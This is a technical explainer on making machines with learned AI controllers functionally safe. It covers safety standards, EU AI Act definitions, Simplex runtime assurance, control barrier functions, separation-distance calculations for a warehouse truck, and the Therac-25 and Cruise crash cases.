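An AI tool that writes the stopping software for a scanner belongs at B1, since the finished software brakes automatically. If the tool is a large language model, it may well be class III, for which the table lists no adequate methods. That seems too strict when engineers can review the finished code line by line, as they would a colleague's.

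The third system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places it at level D. The predictor gives operators a better picture of the leak, while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. This placement is sound for the shutdown, but it would be harder to defend if the plant also relied on operators to evacuate people, because a wrong prediction could delay the evacuation.

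The example truck's learned controller is the hardest to assign to a level. Level C is the natural starting point, because the technical report's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a controller that drives close to people makes the scanner intervene more often. A builder might choose level D because the controller is outside the safety function and the scanner and brakes are separate, but would then have to show that the scanner and brakes protect people whatever the controller commands, including full speed towards a picker. The level matters because the table has no adequate methods for a class III controller at level C, while existing standards suffice at level D.

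### The unfinished standards

IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard that covers software, gives builders little help with AI. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults while a system runs, and recommends against this at SIL 2 and above. It doesn't discuss neural networks that recognise people. An annex to TR 5469 explains how the requirements of IEC 61508-3 apply to AI, but TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements of its own.

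Belliardi (2026), in *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, listed all seven main parts of the third edition of IEC 61508 as still in progress in May. He is secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, though the slides give his own views. He writes that AI in manufacturing has to meet the current standards until the new ones arrive.

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that will contain actual requirements. The committees first planned a single document, but that project ended in May 2024 and the work continued in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as a companion to existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. Belliardi listed all three parts as unfinished in May 2026. The comment period for the third part's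 committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

The delay may reflect a technical problem as well as slow committee work. The work is taking longer than expected, according to an abstract for a symposium talk published by the functional safety company exida. The abstract also raises the question of whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones have yet to be discovered. If crucial methods are missing, publishing the specification won't make class III components acceptable.

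### Whether a learned component may perform a safety function

Michael Bearman, safety officer at the warehouse robot maker Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today that AI should never perform a safety function. He says nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. He wants a safety layer that follows defined, verifiable logic and works even when the navigation system misreads its surroundings.

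Belliardi argues that the safety layer must be independent of the AI that drives and must contain no AI at all. A second neural network with its own camera, computer and brake circuit could meet the first demand but not the second. The case for independence is very strong, because without it one mistake can disable both the driving and the protection. The case against any learned safety function depends on whether engineers can show that a particular network rarely fails dangerously. Belliardi notes some of the difficulties: probabilistic behaviour makes the risk hard to quantify, incidents may not be reproducible, and fixing one fault may mean retraining the whole model.

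*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional safeguards often restrict autonomous machines too much. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other objects. A light barrier cannot do this, so it may stop the machine for a harmless box. The argument is mainly about productivity, though fewer needless stops also give workers less reason to bypass the protection.

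The case for learned perception is stronger for some hazards. A laser scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can detect a warehouse picker's ankles but not her head and arms as she leans out of a rack. A saw's safeguard may have to let wood through but stop for a hand. Distance measurements alone are poorly suited to such cases, and a manually written rule may not cover every glove, sleeve and posture. Ruling out learned perception can leave these hazards with no automatic protection.

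Much of the disagreement disappears if the learned detector can only add protection. On the example truck, the camera could trigger a stop but never cancel one triggered by the scanner. If the camera misses someone, the truck is no more dangerous than with the scanner alone. Bureau of Indian Standards puts AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical. But if the owner uses the camera to justify a higher speed or a smaller scanner field, people depend on the camera, so it moves to level A1 and needs evidence appropriate to that level.

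At least one company already sells a learned safety sensor with a certificate, so assessors do not always reject such products. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The company says the sensor is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and is the first of its kind in the world. SIL 1 permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d, so on its own the sensor would fall short of the level chosen for the example truck. A buyer also cannot work out from the SIL how often the network overlooks people.

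European regulators also allow for them. DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* says that its certification body, Dancert, may examine safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", such as a camera that detects people around robots. DTI, a Danish technology institute, sells these examinations, so it has a commercial interest in such products.

"Never" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is reasonable advice for a warehouse today. A conventional scanner already detects most people in the truck's path at PL d, and using a network instead would replace well-understood protection with something much harder to verify. Learned perception is better used for the hazards the scanner misses.

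### What EU law calls a safety component

Engineers classify a component by the job they give it. The European Union's AI Act also considers what happens when the component fails. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act's definition of a "safety component" in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- **By purpose:** it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people's health and safety or to property.
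- **By failure:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

An AI that only drives the truck does not qualify by purpose, because its maker intends it to move pallets. Recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. Under it, the provider determines the intended purpose, and systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation do not fulfil a safety function. Someone reading only the recital could easily conclude that the driving AI is outside the definition.

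The articles support the opposite reading. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of automation and similar tasks, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. If the truck's driving AI failed, it could steer a loaded truck at a picker, so Article 6(1b) applies whatever the maker intended the AI for.

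The maker could reply that the scanner and brakes would stop the truck, so a failure of the AI alone endangers nobody. The regulation does not specify whether to judge the failure assuming the other safeguards work. Even if it did allow that assumption, the safeguards would have to protect against every dangerous command, including a turn that tips the truck or a movement that drops a pallet from the forks. A driving AI therefore probably falls within the definition on most trucks, and the maker has a serious argument otherwise only where independent safeguards deal with all such failures.

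The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act does. It covers only components that are intended to fulfil a safety function and are sold separately, so it excludes software that only drives the truck. The same program can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act and an ordinary component under the machinery rules, and the maker's duties depend on how the two laws interact. Under both laws, the maker will want to show that the scanner, the brakes and any other limits still work when the driving AI gives its worst possible command.

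## Keeping an AI controller within safe limits

The usual way to protect against an AI controller's worst command is to let the AI drive the machine only while a simpler system could still stop it in time. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, and described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second. Engineers now usually call the general approach runtime assurance. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, it has spread to flight control and spacecraft.

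### Two controllers and a switch

On the example truck, the design has four parts. The learned controller drives while conditions allow it. A simple controller can only cut the drive power and brake. A monitor measures the truck's speed and the distance to the nearest person, and a switching rule determines when control passes to the simple controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while a system was running, and they must design a new switching rule for each use.

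*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she can't verify. She runs the fast one in a compartment where it can rearrange the items on a list but cannot add, delete or change any. A short, verified check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is correct however bad the fast program is.

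Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists because often nobody knows what the correct command is. In Sha's solution, the monitor allows any command, good or bad, that would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could still recover, and rejects all others.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Boeing wrote a sophisticated normal controller for the aircraft and added a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

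### What has to be proved about each part

The main attraction of this design is that nobody has to prove the learned controller drives well. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains this in terms of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. If that argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, a company can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating it. The paper adds that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks this separation between the safety case and the controller. This could happen on the truck if engineers tested the monitor only while last year's controller was driving. A new controller that cuts corners more tightly could then bring the truck into situations where nobody has tested the monitor.

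The other parts need real proof. Engineers have to show that the simple controller stops the truck from every state in which it might have to take over, with the heaviest load and on the worst floor that the operating limits allow. Sha lists three properties to verify:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch.
- **Timeliness:** the simple controller always runs within its deadline.
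- **Fault tolerance:** it still works correctly under every fault that the engineers have assumed could occur.

Designers need upper bounds on how inaccurate and how old the monitor's distance and speed readings can be, and on how often it misses a person. The switching rule must trigger early enough for the simple controller to succeed despite those errors. The rule also needs a sensible condition for handing control back, or the truck will lurch between driving and braking.

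The learned controller may operate only in states from which the simple controller can provably recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) identify this restriction as the main drawback of Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If engineers can prove recovery only for low speeds and wide gaps, the truck will keep falling back to the simple controller even when the learned one is driving safely. Jäger and colleagues address this in mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and switching among them according to the situation.

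### Why independence matters: the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on one computer both to deliver treatment and to prevent overdoses. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. This account comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

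Two of the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. If an operator entered the wrong beam type and corrected it within about eight seconds, only part of the program registered the correction, and the machine fired with inconsistent settings. AECL later measured the resulting dose at about 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 for a normal single treatment. After the first accident, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The second patient died three weeks after being overdosed.

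At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 tripped its fuses and breakers up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then worked normally for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the trips to the same programming error found in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 lacked this protection, so the two machines offer an unusually close comparison of the same error with and without it.

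AECL eventually fitted a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive energy. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safeguard against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, including undiscovered ones. That breadth makes such a circuit valuable, because fixing the bug would have removed only one way to overdose a patient.

Three decades after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that companies were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the interlocks that remained.

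Running the protection on a separate computer is not enough if both computers run the same program. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy shares. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that simply duplicating a learned component also leaves it open to correlated faults, so the backup should use a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor. On the truck, a second copy of the camera network would probably overlook the same reflective jacket. A laser scanner measures distance directly, so it doesn't need to recognise the jacket as a person. Some sharing is unavoidable, since both controllers depend on the same wheels and floor.

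### How much distance to keep

The switching rule needs a distance at which the simple controller must take over. Robot builders calculate it with the protective separation distance, which comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed that specification. Its second part now contains instructions for calculating separation distances. The formula is a sum:

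S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives it as the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction time and stopping time. If no sensor measures that speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre. S_r is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far an arm or leg can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

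The standard is written for robot arms, and its first part excludes applications on mobile platforms, so applying the formula to the example truck is only an analogy. The truck takes 0.3 s to react and another 1 s to brake from 2 m/s. With a picker walking straight towards it:

1.6 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.08 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 3.68 m

At 2 m/s, the truck needs a gap of more than 3.6 m, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. This is more than twice its own stopping distance of 1.6 m, because the picker covers over 2 m while the truck reacts and brakes. At 1 m/s, the truck stops in 0.8 s. The picker covers 1.28 m in that time, and the truck travels 0.3 m while reacting and 0.25 m while braking, so the required gap falls to 1.83 m. Halving the speed therefore halves the gap, which matters a great deal in an aisle where someone is nearly always within 4 m.

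Delay also increases the gap required. The truck and the picker approach each other at 3.6 m/s, so every additional 0.1 s before the brakes act adds 0.36 m. A monitor that checks the gap only ten times a second has to switch at about 4.04 m, because the gap could shrink from 4.04 m to 3.68 m between two checks. If the builder replaces the scanner with a camera and a large neural network, their processing time adds to the delay and therefore to the required gap.

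The result also depends on an accurate stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies a similar formula to a humanoid robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore bases the distance on the longest stop measured and does not claim that the distance is certified. The truck's stopping time varies less, but a full pallet or a wet floor would still lengthen it.

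A machine with a single safety boundary stops abruptly and often. A robot cell can reduce this by using two boundaries. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are clear, slows proportionally as a person approaches the inner field, and stops when the person enters it.

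### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the machine more precisely. It adjusts the learned controller's command just enough to keep a safety margin from running out, instead of switching to another controller.

Engineers start by defining the margin as a function h of the machine's state. For the truck and a stationary person straight ahead, a simple choice is

h = d − v²/(2a)

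where d is the gap in metres, v is the truck's speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can provide. The second term is the braking distance, so h is the distance that would be left over if the truck braked fully now. At 2 m/s with a = 2 m/s², the braking distance is 1 m. A gap of 3 m then gives h = 2 m. A negative h means that the truck can no longer stop in time.

The margin has to shrink whenever the truck approaches someone, so the rule limits how fast:

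dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the rule is. With α = 1 per second, a margin h of 2 m may shrink at no more than 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m at no more than 0.5 m/s. This limit reaches zero when h does, so h never falls below zero.

To turn this into a limit on the truck's acceleration u, note that the gap closes at speed v, while the braking distance changes at the rate vu/a. So

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

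Putting this into the rule and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

For the truck at 2 m/s with α = 1:

| Gap d | Margin h | Limit on acceleration u | What the truck may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² | speed up |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | hold its speed |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | brake fully |

As long as h is zero or more, the limit never requires more braking force than the truck's brakes can deliver.

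A small program, the safety filter, applies the limit many times a second. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories run by AI, describes the usual method. From the commands that satisfy the limit, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI's request. At 3 m, for example, it passes a request for gentle braking unchanged but reduces a requested acceleration of 0.5 m/s² to zero.

A larger α lets the truck keep its speed for longer. With α = 2, it could still accelerate at 3 m, and at 1.5 m it would need to brake at only 1 m/s². But it would have less room for error when it had to brake hard.

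TR 5469, the technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, gives two reasons why a fixed cap on the output is not enough. If the cap is tight enough to be safe in every situation, the learned component behaves like the limiter, and there is little reason to use a learned component. Also, a machine with inertia doesn't respond at once, so whether a command is safe depends on how fast the machine is already moving. The report also warns that barrier functions tend to be conservative and do not actively steer a machine back to safer conditions. It describes using them to detect trouble and then switch to a conventional controller, which amounts to a Simplex design with a barrier function as the monitor.

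### Predictive filters and shields

A good formula for h is easy to write down when a truck approaches one person in a straight line, but much harder to find when the truck is turning into an aisle with two pickers and a raised load. A predictive safety filter replaces the formula with a simulation. Whenever the learned controller proposes a command, the filter simulates carrying it out for a moment and then looks for a plan that would bring the truck safely to rest. If it finds one, it allows the command and stores the plan. If it finds none, it chooses a similar command that does leave a way to stop, or carries out the plan it stored a moment earlier. The truck therefore always has a plan for stopping safely, provided that the simulation is accurate and finishes in time.

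Shielding comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers divide the warehouse into squares, for example one metre wide, and list the forbidden states, such as a truck and a person in the same square. They then work out in advance which moves from each state could lead to a forbidden one, allowing for anything the person might do next. The shield removes those moves from the controller's choices. It can also do this during training, so the controller can learn without hitting anyone. However, a controller that has always trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid people by itself, and it could injure someone if a company later removes the shield.

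| Method | What it checks | What happens if the check fails | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | Whether the simple controller could still recover | The simple controller takes over | A proven recovery region |
| Control barrier function | How fast the margin is shrinking | The filter changes the command as little as it can | A formula for the margin |
| Predictive safety filter | Whether a safe stop would still exist after the command | The filter finds a similar safe command or uses the stored plan | An accurate model and enough computing power |
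| Shield | Whether a move could lead to a forbidden state | The controller must choose another move | A simplified map and a list of forbidden states |

The two kinds of filter usually interfere less than a Simplex switch does, but they have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is moving. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can also cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth near the limit. A plain switch to full braking suits the example truck well because engineers can test it with a stopwatch and a tape measure. They can still put a filter in front of the switch to make hard stops rare.

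### Where the guarantees fail

All four methods come with proofs, and each proof depends on assumptions about the world. Recall the picker who steps out 1 m ahead of the truck. At that moment h is exactly zero, and the rule calls for full braking, which should stop the truck just short of her. In fact the truck hits her at about 1.5 m/s, because the formula leaves out the 0.3 s before the brakes act. The corrected margin is d − 0.3v − v²/(2a), which comes to −0.6 m. Even at a gap of 1.5 m, where the simple formula shows half a metre to spare, the corrected margin is −0.1 m. (Both formulas also assume that she stands still.)

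The truck may brake less strongly than the model predicts. If oil on the floor reduces the deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 1.33 m to brake from 2 m/s, and the filter overestimates the margin by a third of a metre. Engineers can base the model on the lowest deceleration they have measured, but this makes the truck slower.

Failing to detect the person is worse, because the gap d is only the distance to the nearest person the sensors have detected. If they miss the picker, even a filter proven to work correctly will calculate a comfortable margin and let the truck accelerate towards her. Engineers use a monitor to avoid having to certify the learned controller, but if the sensor relies on a neural network, the monitor also depends on a learned component, and they face the same certification problem again. *Synergistic Simplex* responds by applying the two-part design to perception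 as well, pairing learned perception with a simpler safety system.

The filter can only guard against hazards that someone has listed. The function h covers people in front of the truck but has no term for a pallet sliding off the forks. The filter could cause that accident by braking hard with the load raised. Leveson argues that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program met its specification but the specification was wrong. If so, a proof that the filter meets its specification doesn't address the most common cause of software-related accidents. For some machines, stopping is itself a hazard, so the simple controller needs a safer response than braking.

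The proofs are still useful because brakes, sensor delays and a list of hazards are far easier to examine than millions of trained parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime limits, rightly, it seems, as a practical complement to testing and verification, particularly where a learned system cannot be completely verified.

### Trials on real robots

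Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested a barrier function on a ceiling-mounted UR10e, a common collaborative arm. Their margin is the smallest distance they predict between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus a 0.25 m minimum. The prediction accounts for the person's acceleration. They compared two versions against a conventional module that slows or stops the arm according to the separation rules. One version is a plain safety filter, while the other also adjusts the arm's speed along its path and limits how far the arm may stray from that path.

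In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, about four hours, each controller faced the same recorded human movements:

| | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional module | 41 | 100% |
| Plain safety filter | 994 | 62.91% |
| Filter with speed and path control | 789 | 92.91% |

The gain in productivity is very large, but part of it comes from letting the arm leave its path, which the conventional module cannot do. That freedom needs a limit, because the plain filter's evasive swings took the arm into the operator's workspace. On the real arm, the average path error was 1.1 cm with path control and 2.3 cm without it.

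Tests on the real arm also showed limits to the guarantee. When a person moved quickly towards the arm, the margin sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards them, because it could not reverse fast enough. It then braked and backed away. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to deal with this. They still conclude that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", which is too strong given their own recordings. The optimisation also failed to finish in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command for two thousandths of a second, which is unlikely to matter unless failures come in a row.

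In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) put the learned component in the monitor instead. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks beside it. A camera and a neural network located the worker's body parts. Whenever one came too close, the arm slowed to a speed that kept the force of any contact within the specification's limits. The best network cut the time per job by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner, because the scanner's fields have to be larger.

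The networks' measured errors are more useful for judging safety. Up to 4 m from the camera, the networks that locate individual body parts were accurate to about 15 cm in depth. At 6 m, errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre, which would raise the example truck's separation distance from 3.68 m to at least 4.18 m. One type of network did not detect the person at all in certain poses, and increasing the separation distance cannot correct for that. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task, with ten runs per method, and they state that the system is not certified or ready for use.

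Jäger and colleagues tested a mobile robot whose controller had learned by imitating examples. They deliberately introduced faults, and their Simplex design kept the robot safe. Injected faults test a safety layer better than hours of ordinary driving, when the layer may rarely need to intervene. Researchers could test the truck in the same way by having its controller steer at full speed towards a dummy.

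### Learned control in process plants

The longest-running uses of learned control inside fixed limits are in cooling systems and chemical plants. In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff applied them. In 2018, it announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met the safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings before applying them. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

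This is close to a Simplex design, with an untrusted optimiser, a separate check and a simple fallback. Google reported that energy savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. It had deliberately given up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. In 2022, researchers at its sister company DeepMind reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials on the cooling systems of two other facilities.

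The Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used a reinforcement-learning controller to run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not been able to handle this part of the process. The AI had to keep the product within specification and the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies reported that it did so even when changes in the weather disturbed the process.

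The plant later passed to ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in 2023 after it had run for about a year. Yokogawa said the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Part of that gain may come simply from having any controller adjust the valves all day. In 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several such controllers were running at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

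These plants suit the approach for reasons that don't apply to a warehouse. Temperatures and liquid levels usually change over minutes, which gives the fallback plenty of time to act. Ordinary instruments measure the dangerous quantities directly, whereas the truck has to detect a person in a cluttered aisle. Chemical plants also commonly have independent shutdown systems that predate the AI. The published savings show that a learned controller can be useful inside fixed limits. Records of how often the limits had to override the AI, and whether they worked each time, would be better evidence of how well they protect people.

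## Safe states, and machines that cannot simply stop

Most of the safeguards described so far end with the machine braking and standing still. That suits the example truck in an ordinary aisle, but it can be the wrong response for a machine that is holding up a load, cooling a chemical reaction or balancing on two legs.

### Safe from what, and when

A safe state is a condition of the machine in which a given hazard cannot cause harm, so engineers have to specify the hazard and the moment before they can call a state safe. Suppose the example truck is standing in an aisle with its brakes on. It cannot run into a picker in front of it, but a pallet can still slide off its raised forks onto a picker kneeling below. If the truck has stopped with a wheel on someone's foot, the brakes prolong the injury by holding the truck there, although stopping a second earlier would have prevented it.

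Switching a machine off cuts its power but doesn't necessarily make it safe. A truck without power can still roll down a ramp or drop its load. A machine can also be safe with its power on, for example when a motor keeps a robot arm from sagging onto the person beneath it.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

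- **Category 0:** the control system cuts the power to the motors immediately. The machine then coasts, or mechanical brakes stop it.
- **Category 1:** the motors keep their power while they bring the machine to a controlled stop, and lose it once the machine is stationary.
- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power afterwards.

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but it needs brakes that work without power. If the example truck lost drive power at 2 m/s and only rolling resistance slowed it, at perhaps 0.2 m/s², it would coast for 10 m. Builders therefore often use brakes that electricity holds off and springs apply when the power is cut. A category 1 stop is gentler but relies on the motors and their electronics while the machine slows down. Category 2 also relies on them while the machine stands still, so someone working within its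 reach needs a separate monitor that reacts if it starts to move.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the motors unpowered, but some machines are dangerous without power.

### Four hard cases

Spring-applied brakes can hold a crane's hoist when the power fails. But a crane that lifts scrap with an ordinary electromagnet drops the scrap if the magnet loses power, so the magnet needs a backup supply. Stopping a moving crane abruptly is also risky. If a crane travelling at 1 m/s stops instantly with a load on a 10 m cable, the load swings about 1 m further. A controlled stop reduces the swing, but the load could still fall on someone until it is on the ground or nobody can get underneath it.

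A machine's safe state can change with time, as it does in a chemical reactor. Before operators add the ingredients, they can safely switch everything off. Once a heat-producing reaction is under way, cutting all power stops the cooling pump, but the chemicals keep reacting. The mixture heats up, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. In the safe state at this stage, the feed valve is shut and the cooling is running. Engineers can fit the valves with springs that close the feed and open the cooling line when power is lost, but the pump still needs an independent power supply.

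In the third case, the example truck is crossing a railway track in the yard when a picker steps in front of it. The scanner stops the truck, which protects her but leaves the truck in the path of a train. No position on the track is safe from both hazards, so the truck may enter the crossing only when there is room to leave it. If the danger zone is 6 m wide and the truck is 2.5 m long, the truck must travel 8.5 m to clear the zone, which takes 4.25 s at 2 m/s.

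A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. A category 0 stop makes it collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A category 2 stop keeps it standing, but relies on the same motors and balancing software that may have caused the problem. A category 1 stop can work if the robot sits or kneels before losing power, but that takes time, and a robot with a broken knee joint may not be able to do it.

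### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. The most detailed account is a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with a California regulator. The taxi was empty and waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. The table gives times from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

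| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing ahead against the signal and walks through the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
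| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others. The industry calls the intended end point a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal, and in this crash the condition did not account for a person under the car.

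The taxi's software had not registered that she was there. It worked out where the impact had occurred from tracking data from just before the collision. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid all but a raised leg from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the software rejected the spot because of an error in its map.

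Better recognition of people would not by itself have prevented the dragging. The system treated every unidentified object as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response, so the error that mattered was misjudging her position. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view until the taxi came to rest, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A check on the car's wheels, unrelated to detecting people, finally stopped it. Without that check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

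Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 s beforehand to avoid the pedestrian, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses that an immediate response would have avoided contact. But she landed in the lane 0.78 s before impact, so the software would have had to react instantly. His criticism of the earlier seconds is more convincing. The taxi sped up while she was still crossing its lane, and although its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, the software did not account for the possibility of one.

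There is no such dispute about the dragging. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is known. He also suggests waiting briefly for remote staff. In this case, remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so a pause of a few seconds would have given them a chance to keep it still. Staying put can be dangerous on a fast road, but this taxi was on a city street and already in the outside lane.

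More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators on 3 October 2023. At the meeting, Cruise's representatives relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which followed the suspension, covered the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and stated that its software update would have kept the taxi stationary.

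### Standards for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard covers an industrial robot that falls over without power. BSI, Britain's standards body, has published a proposal for one. According to the proposal, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving from place to place, and ISO 13482 for robots that assist people doesn't apply to industrial sites.

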